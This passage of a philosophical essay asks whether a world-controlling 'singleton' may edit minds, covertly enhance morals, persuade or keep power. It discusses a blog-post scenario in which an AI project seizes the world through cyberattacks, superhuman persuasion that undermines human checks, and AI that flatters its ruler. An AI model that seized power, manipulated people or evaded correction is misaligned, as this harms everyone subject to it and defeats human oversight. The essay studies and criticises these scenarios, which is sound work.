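A singleton could alter minds far more sparingly. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagine a computer that monitors every human mind and can change one within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only to prevent terrible acts such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide to kill, or has just decided to, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea.

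Everything else stays possible, including petty theft and tax evasion, which Persson and Savulescu (2016) mention in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*. They draw the line there because they think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only by preventing something worse. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes their view that any loss of freedom "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims". They accept that the machine goes further than the law, since a criminal can break a law and risk punishment but can't even try to do what the machine prevents.

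The idea was partly a reply to the bioethicist John Harris, who had criticised proposals to make people behave better with drugs or genetic changes. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), Harris quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks being good requires this freedom to fall, because "there is no virtue in doing what you must". People often know what is right, but they still have to choose to do it.

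Persson and Savulescu answer with an example based on the work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A woman weighs the reasons and decides to do the right thing. She doesn't know that a mechanism in her brain would have forced this decision on her if she had been about to make a wrong one. Because she chooses well, the mechanism does nothing. She couldn't have decided otherwise, but she decides for the same reasons as anyone else and seems to deserve the same praise. Similarly, a guest who stays in a room because she likes it there stays freely, even if somebody has secretly locked the door. Harris replies that the guest isn't free to leave. That is true, but she can still be staying by choice.

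The example works for nearly everyone, since few people ever come close to murder. They would keep whatever virtue they have, though they might not know it. A man whose murderous rage suddenly passed could never tell whether he had overcome it himself or the machine had stopped it.

The God Machine does nothing for the people whose minds it changes. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) asks whether anything can count as moral enhancement if it denies people the possibility of autonomously choosing to try to be good. Persson and Savulescu partly agree, since they don't count the mechanism in Frankfurt's example as moral enhancement either. It improves nobody's motives. So the case for the God Machine has to rest on the victims it saves, and that case is powerful. Persson and Savulescu cite Ivan Karamazov in Dostoevsky's novel, who describes a couple's abuse of their small daughter and asks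 why anyone should learn about good and evil if that requires such suffering. It is hard to imagine how people who value the freedom to fall could justify it to the girl. As Pugh (2017) points out in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, they have to explain why that freedom should outweigh the value of people behaving morally.

But a singleton that can rewrite a brain in nanoseconds could presumably also save the victim by jamming a gun or stopping a raised hand. A man whose gun jams still knows that he tried to shoot his brother. He can be horrified at himself and ask for help, and his brother can keep away from him. Under the God Machine, a woman could live for years with a husband who decided every week to murder her, and neither of them would find out.

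This also makes another dispute between Harris and Persson and Savulescu less important. Harris objects that the God Machine would prevent people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could learn from smaller mistakes, and that some lessons are too horrific to be worth having. A singleton that only jams the gun doesn't have to choose between preventing the murder and letting the attacker learn from it, because a failed murder can teach him nearly as much as a successful one. The God Machine would spare the brother the terror of seeing the gun, but that benefit seems too small to justify editing people's minds and hiding the edits from them.

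Harris also asks who would supervise the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest an elected assembly, which could regularly review the machine and add borderline acts to the forbidden list if people started committing them often. Some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people who haven't consented, would always be forbidden, and others would always be permitted. If the members were about to change either group, the machine would alter their decision. Persson and Savulescu defend this by noting that democracies make mistakes, citing Hitler's rise to power as an example.

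At this point the God Machine is producing approval of itself. The assembly would always leave the permanent lists alone, whatever its members would otherwise have thought, so its decisions would be no evidence that the lists were right. The lists might well contain errors, because somebody has to define "innocent" and "killing", and people disagree about abortion and war. An ordinary constitution can protect people from a murderous majority by invalidating its vote, without stopping anyone from casting it. The members could then keep arguing that a definition was wrong, and others could hear them.

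The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to the machine even when it is idle. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, he applies Pettit's account of domination and notes that a technique for removing murderous intentions could control people's motives much more generally. He concludes that the machine takes away people's freedom altogether. That is too strong, because someone the machine has never touched is surely freer than someone whose every thought it edits. But his objection would still apply even if the machine behaved well, and the permanent lists make the problem worse by putting part of the machine beyond anyone's control.

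### Secret improvement

Moral enhancement means changing a person's brain or dispositions so that they behave better. Persson and Savulescu want scientists to look for biological ways of doing this because small groups may soon be able to kill millions of people. They have argued that if a safe and effective treatment is found, it should be compulsory.

The drugs now proposed for changing what people want are not promising. Savulescu and Persson's 2012 paper describes experiments with the hormone oxytocin. Volunteers who inhaled it before a game entrusted considerably more money to their partners than those who inhaled a placebo. But in another experiment, which asked people to imagine sacrificing one person to save several, those who had taken oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own. Race made no significant difference among those who had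 taken the placebo. Sparrow remarks that a drug would have to be very good to make us love only what deserves it.

Crutchfield (2019), in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, assumes that scientists have solved this problem and that the treatment is necessary to prevent "ultimate harm", meaning human extinction or a life so bad it isn't worth living. He argues that if moral enhancement should be compulsory, it should also be secret. Because the treatment would protect whole populations, he considers it a public health measure like vaccination, and he compares two ways of running it. In the open programme, doctors give the treatment to children and write it in their records. In the secret one, children receive it along with their vaccines, and their parents are not told. The secret programme might also deliver it through the water supply or the ventilation of public buildings.

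Crutchfield thinks the secret programme would prevent more harm, because people can't refuse a treatment they don't know about. He thinks it would also protect liberty better, since nobody would have to fine or imprison those who refuse, and that it would be more equal and fairer, because the rich couldn't pay a fine to avoid treatment. He concedes that the open programme does better on transparency, solidarity and perhaps trust, but thinks these matter less.

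He expects most readers to worry about autonomy, which he understands as governing oneself by one's own desires and values. He replies that unnoticed influences affect people's moral choices all the time. In one experiment, people who had just found a dime in a phone booth were much more likely to post a letter that somebody seemed to have lost. He also argues that secrecy helps, because people will more easily embrace their new values as their own if they don't know where the values came from. He thinks the dishonesty is more like a white lie when compared with the risk to humanity.

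His conclusion is conditional, and he accepts that someone who finds a secret programme intolerable could use the argument to reject compulsion instead. *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (Crutchfield 2021) goes further and argues that the treatment should be both compulsory and secret.

His accounting of liberty is odd because he counts the penalties for refusing as a loss of liberty but ignores that the secret programme takes away the chance to refuse. By the same method, a prison that secretly drugged its inmates until they wanted to stay would be freer than one with locked doors, because the guards would never have to stop anyone.

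His point about values has the same weakness as the commenter's plan for universal happiness. People would embrace their new values because the programme had hidden the reason to doubt them. Alexander Zambrano argues in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy* that respect for autonomy favours an open programme, which Crutchfield rejects in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019). Zambrano seems right, because someone who knows about the treatment can examine her new feelings, decide whether to trust them, and campaign to end the programme. The person who found a dime could also find out about the experiment afterwards.

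Secrecy is a problem in itself. Immanuel Kant held in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if they depend on a principle that one can't make public. This allows some secrets. A public law can let the police plan a raid without warning, for example, and citizens can argue about whether it should. But a public law allowing secret doses would lead people to test the water for them. Crutchfield also believes that people who know they have had the treatment won't benefit from it, so the policy itself has to be secret. A secret policy would violate one of the public health frameworks he relies on, which requires officials to justify any restriction publicly.

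A secret programme would also be very hard to correct. If the drug made one person in a thousand suicidal, doctors outside the programme would look for the cause without knowing the drug existed. Sparrow adds that making people docile would probably be easier than making them good. Nobody outside the programme could tell which it was doing.

A singleton has less excuse for any of this than a government does. Crutchfield's argument works only if the treatment is necessary, and a singleton that can close any laboratory developing a plague doesn't need to change the morals of the people who work there. A weaker singleton might reply that it would otherwise have to search every home. But people would know about the searches, and could complain and press for fewer. The singleton could also offer the treatment openly to anyone who wants it. Crutchfield doubts this would help, since the people who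 volunteer are not the ones we should fear. He is probably right, but the singleton would have other ways to restrain the rest.

### Happiness from above

Secret treatment would at least be meant to protect other people. In Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), powerful aliens want to change humans for the humans' own good. A human expedition meets two alien species. The Baby-Eaters eat their young, and the horrified humans want to stop them. The Super Happy People feel much the same about humans, who allow themselves and their children to suffer, and plan to end that suffering by altering human minds.

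The story has two endings, and in one of them people prevent the change by destroying a star system with a population of 15 billion. One reader complained that a life without suffering didn't seem bad enough to justify this. That is a fair complaint about the ending, but the aliens could be in the wrong even if the sacrifice made to stop them is far too great. People's gratitude afterwards wouldn't justify the change either, since the gratitude would be part of it.

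The harder problem is staying consistent, because if a singleton may stop wolves from killing deer, it is not obvious why the Super Happy People should be forbidden to stop people from feeling grief.

One difference is that the wolf benefits from predation while the deer does all the suffering. A widow's grief comes from her own love for the person she lost, and she may not want to be rid of either the grief or the love. This doesn't cover everything the aliens object to. A child with earache hasn't chosen it, and her parents would be treating her badly if they refused her a painkiller because they thought suffering builds character. The aliens would be right to give her the painkiller, but they would not be entitled to remove her capacity for grief before she was old enough to have an opinion about it.

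A singleton has to guess what a deer would want, but it can also ask a person, and it needs a very good reason to overrule her answer. Her answer matters if she understands her own life well enough to have a view about it, and she doesn't lose that understanding when a more intelligent species arrives. The Super Happy People might say that compared with them, humans understand no more than deer do. But if that were enough to justify overruling humans, nobody would have any rights against someone cleverer.

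The comparison is most awkward for plans to redesign predators. Curing a deer of maggots leaves its mind alone, but making a wolf lose interest in hunting changes what the wolf wants, which is close to what the aliens plan to do to us. Wolves have no considered view about hunting, and they harm others when they hunt. Together, these facts may justify stopping the wolf, but they are weaker reasons for altering its mind if a fence and a supply of cultivated meat would be enough.

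The singleton could offer human beings a life without pain or grief, and let anyone who accepted change their mind later. Imposing such a life would make a difference only to those who would have refused it.

### When persuasion becomes manipulation

If the singleton may not install approval in people, it can still try to persuade them. Honest argument can change people's minds without wronging them, but con men also persuade by talking, so it matters which kinds of persuasion are acceptable.

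Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, contrasts moral education with altering someone's brain. A teacher uses language and has to be able to justify what he teaches if his pupil asks, and the pupil's reply might, in principle, change the teacher's mind. Someone who gives another person a drug treats that person as an object, and the only question is whether the drug works. Sparrow thinks this difference would remain even if the lesson and the drug had the same effect on the brain.

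We can ask two questions about any attempt to persuade. Would it still work if the persuader disclosed everything about the method, including what he left out and why he chose this moment? And does it work by giving people reasons relevant to the decision? Honest persuasion should pass both tests, including when a doctor wants a patient to accept a vaccine.

| What the doctor does | Would it work if fully disclosed? | Does it engage reasons? |
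|---|---|---|
| Explains the benefits and the risks | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions only the true facts in its favour | Less well | Yes |
| Waits to ask until the patient is exhausted | Probably not | No |
| Gives the patient a drug that makes people agreeable | Yes | No |

The second and fourth rows show why one question isn't enough. A selection of true facts gives the patient reasons, but it relies on her not knowing about the facts left out. The drug works even on someone who knows she has taken it, as alcohol does. Appeals to emotion can pass, as when a photograph of a child with measles frightens her but the case is typical, so her fear is a response to something real.

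The test becomes harder to apply when the persuader is much more capable than the audience. A singleton might be able to make a convincing case for almost anything using only true statements. Each of its arguments would offer reasons, but nobody in the audience could find the flaws in the bad arguments.

Full disclosure would then have to include that the singleton could have persuaded the same people of the opposite. Suppose it convinces 99% of listeners when it is right and 98% when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a listener who starts out undecided, at 50%, should move only to 50.3% after being convinced. If the speaker instead convinces 80% of listeners when right and 20% when wrong, she should move to 80%. So the better the singleton gets at winning arguments for false conclusions, the weaker its listeners' agreement is as evidence that it is right. In the extreme case, their agreement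 is no better as evidence than that of the reprogrammed population, even though the singleton used only words.

Announcing this danger might not help, since a charming admission of bias is a good way to win trust. Measuring it would be more useful. Volunteers could hear the singleton argue for randomly chosen answers, some true and some false, to questions that independent experts had already settled. If it persuaded them of the false answers nearly as often as the true ones, people should give its speeches on similar questions very little weight.

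The singleton could still help people think. They can safely accept a mathematical proof from even the most skilled persuader if anyone can check it with independent software, because persuasion can't make an invalid proof pass. For a claim about slaughterhouses, the singleton could open the buildings to visitors and release footage from inside. It could also publish the best objections to its own view and help the other side write them. It should make the same case to everyone in public, because in private it could tell a farmer that a policy is about his debts and a priest that it is about mercy, without either knowing what the other had heard.

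Few moral questions can be checked the way a proof can. Whether a family should give up its Easter lamb depends partly on facts the family can check, but also on how much the tradition matters to them. Here the singleton should state its view briefly, answer questions and leave the family time to talk it over alone. It may be confident that it knows what they would conclude if they were better informed, but if it persuades them by methods they can't follow, they won't be able to defend that conclusion or notice if the singleton was wrong.

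Keeping quiet can be wrong too. If children are dying from well water that villagers believe is clean, the singleton should tell the villagers that the water is unsafe and show them how to test it. It has much less reason to campaign on whether it should stay in power, because it has a stake in the answer, and the more persuasive it is, the less a vote in its favour would prove.

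## Keeping the power, sharing it or giving it up

A singleton that never manipulates anyone still has to decide whether to keep ruling. It may lack the right to rule even if it governs well and people see little point in its stepping down. A ruler with that right is legitimate, which normally means that it may enforce its decisions and that people have some duty to obey them. Whether a singleton should keep its power depends partly on whether good policies could give it that right.

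### Whether good government is enough

The best argument that a singleton could rule legitimately comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify placing one person's will under another's. On his "service conception", an authority exists to serve the people it directs. Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that it must pass two tests. First, you would do what you have reason to do more reliably by following its orders than by judging for yourself. Second, acting well on the matter is more important than making your own decision. A legitimate order should rest mainly on reasons you already had, and it replaces those reasons rather than adding one more to weigh. In Placani's example, a yacht club's board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who has good reason to leave the marina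 to the board doesn't weigh the ban against the fun of a water slide, because the board has already taken that fun into account.

Under Raz's theory, a wise singleton would have authority over only some parts of life. It would pass both of Raz's tests on many matters, such as how much of a drug is safe to take. But it would fail the second test on whom a woman should marry, even if it could pick a better husband than she could.

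Raz also requires that people be able to know that the authority is legitimate. Placani doubts that they often can. People may accept an authority's legitimacy as a working assumption without having grounds to believe in it, and they may be unable to compare the value of deciding for themselves with the value of getting things right. This is a particular problem under a singleton, which might control every source that could contradict it, whereas a patient can ask a second doctor. A related difficulty, raised in *Authority and Expertise*, is that citizens of a society with many outlooks often have reason to follow different experts.

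Being able to play a role also doesn't by itself establish authority, as *The Role of Authority* argues against Raz. A passenger doesn't become the bus driver by being better at driving. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's first test also fails to capture what makes a democracy legitimate. Even if a panel of transport experts would set slightly better fares than an elected council, passengers don't owe the panel any money.

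The philosopher David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the step from knowing best to having authority the "expert/boss fallacy". You may be right, he says, but what makes you boss? He defended this view in a 2006 Cato Unbound exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought economists should have more say over policy. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy*, Estlund argued that if some reasonable citizens could doubt the economists, the economists' say-so can't justify enforcing a decision on everyone. In *On Bosses*, he allowed that there can be legitimate bosses, but said a claim of expertise has to be acceptable to people generally, though not to the crazy. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund came close to assuming democracy in order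 to defend it.

Caplan has a point, since a lot depends on whom Estlund counts as reasonable. But a singleton would fail even a loose version of the condition, because billions of people, most of them sane, hold religious or moral views that imply it would be badly wrong about something.

Kant would object even if everyone agreed that the ruler knew best. *On the Relationship of Theory to Practice in Political Right* describes a government that treats its subjects as a father treats young children, so that they wait passively for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism", however kind the ruler is. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004) connects the passage with his view that government exists to protect people's freedom to choose and pursue their own ends.

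A singleton could meet Kant's objection to paternal government by protecting its subjects' freedom and letting them pursue happiness in their own way. On Pettit's account, it would still dominate them, as a kind master dominates his slaves, because it could abandon that restraint whenever it liked. They would need some control over the singleton to end the domination, and good policies alone don't give them that.

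Good policies can still justify particular acts by a singleton without entitling it to keep its power. If a bus driver faints, a passenger may grab the wheel without asking the other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to drive the route from then on. Similarly, a singleton that stops a nuclear war may have acted rightly, but it should then look for a safe way to give up control.

### The first year

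The blog post *So you've taken over the world* advises someone in this position. Its imagined reader ran an AI project a few weeks ahead of its competitors. To avoid an estimated 25% chance of everyone dying, they used cyberattacks to cripple the competitors' research, then built enough robots to control the world. The author can't think of plausible circumstances in which this would have been right, but wants to know what such a person should do next.

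The first danger is that everything depends on one person, who might have a stroke and go mad. That person is also under great stress, which makes mistakes more likely, and power may change them for the worse. Friends and colleagues may be too frightened to give honest advice. The AI has been excellent at strategy, but its training may not have made it reliable about what is right.

| Deadline | What the author advises |
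|---|---|
| First day | Have AI look for anything important that you are failing to track. Choose a council of people you admire and give it a short constitution. It takes over in a month unless you change the plan |
| First week | Reduce violent conflict with as little intervention as possible. Press ahead with automated medical research |
| First month | Guarantee important rights to people and organisations. Design a better interim government. Tell the world what has happened |
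| First year | Give everyone access to superhuman AI advice. Start becoming wiser yourself. Set up research on how to develop AI further without losing control of it |

The best idea here is the council's automatic takeover, because it removes the ruler even if nobody acts, whereas inaction normally keeps rulers in office. But the ruler can still amend the plan on the twenty-ninth day, and by then he may have convinced himself that he should stay. It would be safer if only the council could extend his time.

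The announcement probably comes too late. By the end of the month he may have ruled for weeks without most people knowing, so they would have had no chance to object. If he fears that an early announcement would start a panic or a war, he could at least tell the council everything on the first day and let it choose the date.

To get honest advice, the author suggests making some people so secure that the ruler couldn't destroy them even if he became angry. This means permanently giving up some power over them, because advisers who know that he can withdraw their protection will go on flattering him. The ruler should be unable to cancel this protection, but a later parliament could replace it with something better. The protection therefore need not conflict with the author's advice not to lock things in early, and to include a "release valve" by which, for example, a large majority could undo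 a mistake.

A ruler with near-total power seems to face two main challenges. He needs wisdom most when it is hardest to get, and he has to decide how soon to give up power. If he rushes, he may make huge mistakes, but seizing power has already harmed people, and each day he keeps it adds to the harm. He can reduce this conflict by deciding separately about each of his powers. He may need to keep the means of stopping an attack until somebody else can take over that job. That reason doesn't apply to schools, courts or the ownership of distant planets, so he could return schools and courts to those who ran them before and leave open who owns the planets.

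### Whether secure power corrupts

A longer interim would matter less if secure rulers tended to improve. In the online debate *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026), Seth Herd argues that they do. He thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and behave worst when they are frightened or competing. A ruler with secure power and an honest, brilliant AI adviser would have no rivals to fear and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd therefore suggests that secure power "purifies". He puts the chance of good or very good results at 90–99% and the chance of something truly horrible at 1–10%, but stresses that he is very unsure.

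His opponent, who writes as cousin_it, thinks people usually fare worse the less they can hold their ruler to account. Leopold II of Belgium was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so his character can't explain the difference. A ruler who no longer needs anyone's labour might not be kinder, since the early United States had little use for Native Americans' labour but wanted their land. A ruler rich enough to keep favourites could instead design creatures he liked better than us.

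Herd replies that secure power would remove the causes of these atrocities. Leopold wanted rubber, and many kings faced torture or death if they lost their thrones. Other disasters came from bad information. In 1959 the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised to triple its meat deliveries, slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock to do it, and ruined production for years. A ruler with a truthful AI would have known that the promise was absurd.

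This is a good reason not to apply the historical record directly. Evidence about fear and scarcity transfers poorly to a ruler who faces neither, but evidence about ideology and vanity transfers much better. Someone who believes that homosexuality is a sickness might impose a cure because he feels secure enough to do as he thinks right. One commenter noted that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them. Herd answered that the easiest way to be admired is to do a lot of good, but it may be easier for the ruler to have the AI make people admire him.

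The ruler also chooses the adviser. cousin_it expects rulers to want a "yes-man AI", as they have always wanted yes-men. Herd thinks a capable AI would flatter a ruler only if he asked it to, and that he would remember asking. But people often ask for flattery without using the word, and a ruler who told his adviser to be more constructive might get flattery without noticing.

Psychologists have tested milder kinds of power. In a 1972 experiment by David Kipnis, some students acting as managers could change workers' pay or fire them, while others had to rely on persuasion. The more powerful managers tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of their work and were less interested in meeting them socially. In a 2015 study by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, leaders chose how to divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and options enriched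 themselves at the group's expense more often. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of greater power.

The second study is a problem for Herd because the followers couldn't punish or replace their leader, so insecurity can't explain the greed. It is only a partial test, though, since the leaders could still gain by leaving others with less. In 2012, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found that power made people more selfish if morality was not very important to their sense of who they were, and less selfish if it was. All of these experiments were much shorter than a ruler's reign, and no experiment could give a volunteer near-total power.

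Herd also argues that even a ruler who starts out with dull or selfish plans seems unlikely to stick to them for centuries without ever wanting something wiser. A commenter replied that comfort breeds complacency, and that the ruler might change himself for the worse before he thought of changing for the better. Suppose that each day he has a small chance *g* of starting to reflect in a way that makes him good for ever, and a small chance *b* of doing something that rules this out, such as editing his own curiosity. The chance that he ends up good is then about *g*/(*g* + *b*). If *b* is twice *g*, this is one third, however long the change takes. So a long reign helps only if good changes are more likely than bad ones, and Herd and the commenter disagree about whether they are.

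Even Herd's own figures are a poor argument for letting one person keep the power, because a 5% chance of horror for everyone, with nobody able to stop it, is an enormous risk. Herd agrees that it would be better not to build such an obedient AI, or to build one with good values of its own. He defends concentrated power mainly as less dangerous than giving everybody an AI that could take over the world.

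### A rule for people who trust themselves

Yudkowsky's October 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* suggests that power corrupts because people evolved a tendency to seize it, sincerely believing that they would use it for everyone, and then to use it for themselves. Ancestors who did this left more descendants. He compares such a person to a program running on corrupted hardware. If seizing power seems right to someone, this is only weak evidence that it is right, because it would seem right even if it were wrong.

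Yudkowsky therefore recommends a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so really would be good for the tribe. The rule has to cover these real cases because everyone who wants an exception believes that his own case is one of them. Yudkowsky thinks the ends can matter, but that people with biased judgement get better results by following the rule than by trying to spot the exceptions.

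Herd's debate contains a good example of the thinking the rule is meant to stop. A commenter suggested that decent people might refuse to take over the world even if they could do it without bloodshed. Herd thought they would drop their scruples once a sufficiently reliable AI told them that everyone might otherwise die. The person in the blog post started the same way, with an AI's advice and a 25% risk. The same bias could affect a ruler judging whether the world is ready for him to leave, so somebody else should make that judgement.

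Yudkowsky exempts artificial minds because, he says, a well-designed AI would have no evolved circuits for abusing power. He compares such an AI becoming corrupt to it starting to bleed red blood. He would even accept its decision to kill one innocent person to save five if there were no other way, though he expects a superintelligence to find an alternative.

He is right that a machine needn't share our weakness, but he assumes that somebody has built it well. A machine that learned from human writing might pick up human excuses, and outsiders might be unable to tell. His point also addresses only corruption, and an incorruptible machine could still dominate people as thoroughly as a human ruler could.

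### Handing over the decision

A ruler who plans to give up power has to decide who gets it next. The five main options differ in who counts and in how much later generations could change.

| Arrangement | Who is counted | Who can reverse it | What is locked in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A council | Its members | The members, or whoever can dismiss them | The first choice of members, if they name their own successors |
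| A democratic constitution | Citizens with a vote | Voters, often only by a special majority | Any clauses that no majority may amend |
| The long reflection | Everyone who can take part | The participants, until they decide to act | A ban on irreversible acts, and some means of enforcing it |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | All humans now alive, as they would be if wiser | Nobody outside, unless the design includes a veto | The people it starts from and the method of combining their wishes |
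| The version for all sentient beings | Every being that can feel | As above | Also a test of sentience and a way to weigh different beings |

A council is quick to set up and removes the single point of failure. Suppose that each candidate has an independent 5% chance of being truly horrible, which is within Herd's range. A council of nine then has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of a horrible majority, but a 37% chance of at least one horrible member, so no member should be able to command the machines alone. The members also have to be independent, because a council of nine friends who share the ruler's blind spots may be hardly safer than his own rule. Drawing some members by lot from the whole world would help, though most would need time to learn the job.

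A democratic constitution does the most to end domination, because people can dismiss those who govern them. Kant might have accepted an absolute ruler who was working towards such a constitution. The political theorist Robert Taylor argues that Kant's support for enlightened absolutism was lasting, but that Kant saw it as a stage towards self-government, with the monarch himself starting the change.

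King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan gave up executive power in 1998, had a constitution drafted and abdicated in 2006, although many of his subjects wanted him to stay. The country held its first elections for the lower house of parliament in 2008. But around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people had fled or been forced out under the same king in the early 1990s, and those still in refugee camps couldn't vote. A ruler who decides who counts as a citizen before giving up power can determine much of what the voters later choose.

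A world constitution would have the same problem on a larger scale, since animals, young children and future generations have no vote. Fixed protections could help, as could a guaranteed right to leave a community. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that abolishes democracy or the protection of human dignity. This is also lock-in, but it leaves most other decisions open. But a clause that permanently defined who has dignity might exclude digital minds for ever.

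The long reflection would postpone the largest decisions. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, to work out what future would be best. In the meantime, people could carry on with ordinary life, such as building houses and curing diseases, but they couldn't send out probes to claim the galaxy.

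William MacAskill's 2025 essays for Forethought give a reason to spend that long. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that, if it survives, the future will achieve only 10% of its possible value. The expected loss from extinction is then 20% of 10%, or 2% of what was possible, while the expected loss from a disappointing future is 80% of 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as large. These numbers are illustrative guesses, but a comfortable world could still fall far short of its possible value, for instance by mistreating a kind of mind that nobody recognises as a mind. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that few possible futures are really good, and that people won't reach one just by avoiding disasters.

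Robin Hanson wanted a holder of unlimited power to avoid sudden moves, but in 2021 he called the long reflection a crazy idea. He objected that only a powerful world government could stop everyone from making irreversible changes, and that such a government might never give up its power. A singleton already has the necessary power, so the serious worry is that it might never give it up. The participants might also come to agree because of fashion or fatigue. If several groups thought separately for a few decades and reached the same conclusion, that would be better evidence for it than agreement within one group that talked constantly.

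### What everyone would want

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, then act where those wishes agree. In one of his examples, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without getting him the diamond he wants.

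The example of the boxes is easy because the man is wrong only about a fact. It is much harder to say what a devout woman would want if she knew more, because the order in which she learned things might determine whether her faith was strengthened or destroyed. The machine would need a rule for choosing between these two later selves, and letting either self choose the rule would already favour that self.

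Combining people's wishes is no easier. If the machine acts whenever 51% of the extrapolated people agree, the result is majority rule by hypothetical people, but if it waits for 99%, it may do very little. The researcher Seth Baum points out that designers can't leave all such matters to the machine, because before it can start they have to decide whose views count, how to identify those views and how to combine them.

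Suppose the method works and shows that people would abolish animal farming if they understood it better. If the singleton acted on that result, the Swiss voters who rejected a much milder reform would live under a decision they had supposedly made but didn't recognise. The prediction may be excellent evidence about what they ought to vote for, but it isn't consent, just as a doctor's accurate prediction that a patient would agree to an operation isn't consent when the patient is awake and refusing. The singleton could instead publish the prediction with its reasons and let people vote again.

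Yudkowsky considered a safeguard, a "Last Judge" who could look at the planned outcome and stop it. He also thought the machine should be able to replace its starting rules if people would want that. Both make the plan less rigid, but the judge would be a single person, and the replacement would depend on the original rules having worked.

The standard version includes only human wishes, so animals would matter only to the extent that people cared about them after reflection. The sentientist version includes the wishes or interests of every sentient being from the start. Its defenders ask us to imagine a machine that extrapolates only men's wishes. Men might decide on reflection to treat women as equals, but no woman should have to rely on that. Hens have even less reason to rely on human reflection, given how people have treated them so far. If people spread life to other planets because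 they found it beautiful, or ran detailed simulations of natural history, they could create suffering far greater than any on Earth.

Yudkowsky replies that if wiser people would want to include animals, the standard version will include them anyway, and if they wouldn't, it is unclear what right the designers have to insist on it. But leaving animals out is also a choice the designers impose, and they have no neutral way to draw up the first list.

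The practical difficulties are more serious. If the machine acted on what a hen would want if she understood economics, it is unclear whose wishes it would be following, because an animal with that understanding would hardly be a hen. If each sentient being counted equally and ants were sentient, humans would together have about one vote in 2.4 million. Somebody could also gain influence by creating vast numbers of digital minds. A more cautious approach would be to consult people about how they want to live, while guaranteeing every sentient being protection from severe suffering whatever people conclude. This protection would not require working out a hen's considered views, since we can know without them that she doesn't want a broken leg.

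### The case for never centralising

All five arrangements assume that there has to be a highest authority. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines why that idea attracts people. Scott Alexander, whose Archipelago has a united government, had argued elsewhere that competition gradually destroys whatever doesn't help people compete, and that the only escape is a "Gardener" who tends the whole universe according to human values. Alexander acknowledged that central control risks producing a Stalin. Carlsmith reads him as willing to take that risk, but doesn't try to settle when it would be worth taking.

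Carlsmith is especially worried by a picture in which agents differ only in their values and their power. Normally you might step aside for a wiser leader, such as Lincoln. But if you could both make yourselves as wise as you liked, only your values would still differ, and you would naturally trust your own. By that reasoning, everyone would want the job. People could also object to little about a power-hungry AI except its values, though they might have thought that seeking so much control was itself wrong. Carlsmith wants to keep the lessons about pluralism, individual rights, and checks and balances that people learned from earlier attempts at total control, but he doesn't reject the use of power, and he shares much of the fear of AI.

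In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann go further. They agree with Karl Popper that "Who should rule?" is the wrong question, because it assumes a single ruler. They regard civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, made up of people, firms and machines that make requests of one another. It has no overall goal, but because people normally trade only when they expect to benefit, it tends to change in ways that make some people better off and nobody worse off. They argue that if designers can give one supreme AI the right goal, they should also be able to prevent it from taking over. In their view, designers should use that ability to spread many AIs among different owners, so that each checks the others and nobody has to settle moral philosophy first.

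Voluntary trade is good protection for those who take part in it. But a farmer and a butcher can both gain from a deal that is terrible for the pig, and slave traders dealt voluntarily with one another. So a civilisation without a goal may still do enormous harm to anyone who has nothing to bargain with.

Herd objects that some of the many owners will be vicious. If 10,000 groups each have an AI that could design a plague, and each group has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.5% a year and 63% over ten years. cousin_it answers that defences improve too, since somebody else's AI can cure a virus made in a basement. If the defences stop 99.9% of attacks, the ten-year risk falls to about 0.1%. They therefore disagree mostly about whether defence can keep up with every new weapon, including ones nobody has thought of yet. cousin_it is surely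 right that it sometimes will, but Herd's objection holds if it fails even once.

Peterson and colleagues take this danger seriously. For advanced weapons built molecule by molecule, they suggest a network of automatic monitors that watch one another and reveal information to humans only when something meets criteria agreed in advance. Several powers would have to switch it on together, and they admit they have no simple answer if one side strikes first. They say the finished system would maintain "an effective monopoly of force". By Bostrom's definition this comes very close to a singleton, although it has no ruler. Whether somebody can steer a power at will or it can do only a few things, like the night watchman, may matter more than whether there is one power or many.

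An existing singleton could be reckless to dissolve itself all at once, because the next group to seize its machines might be worse. It could instead disperse its powers gradually, starting with those that nobody could use to take back the rest.

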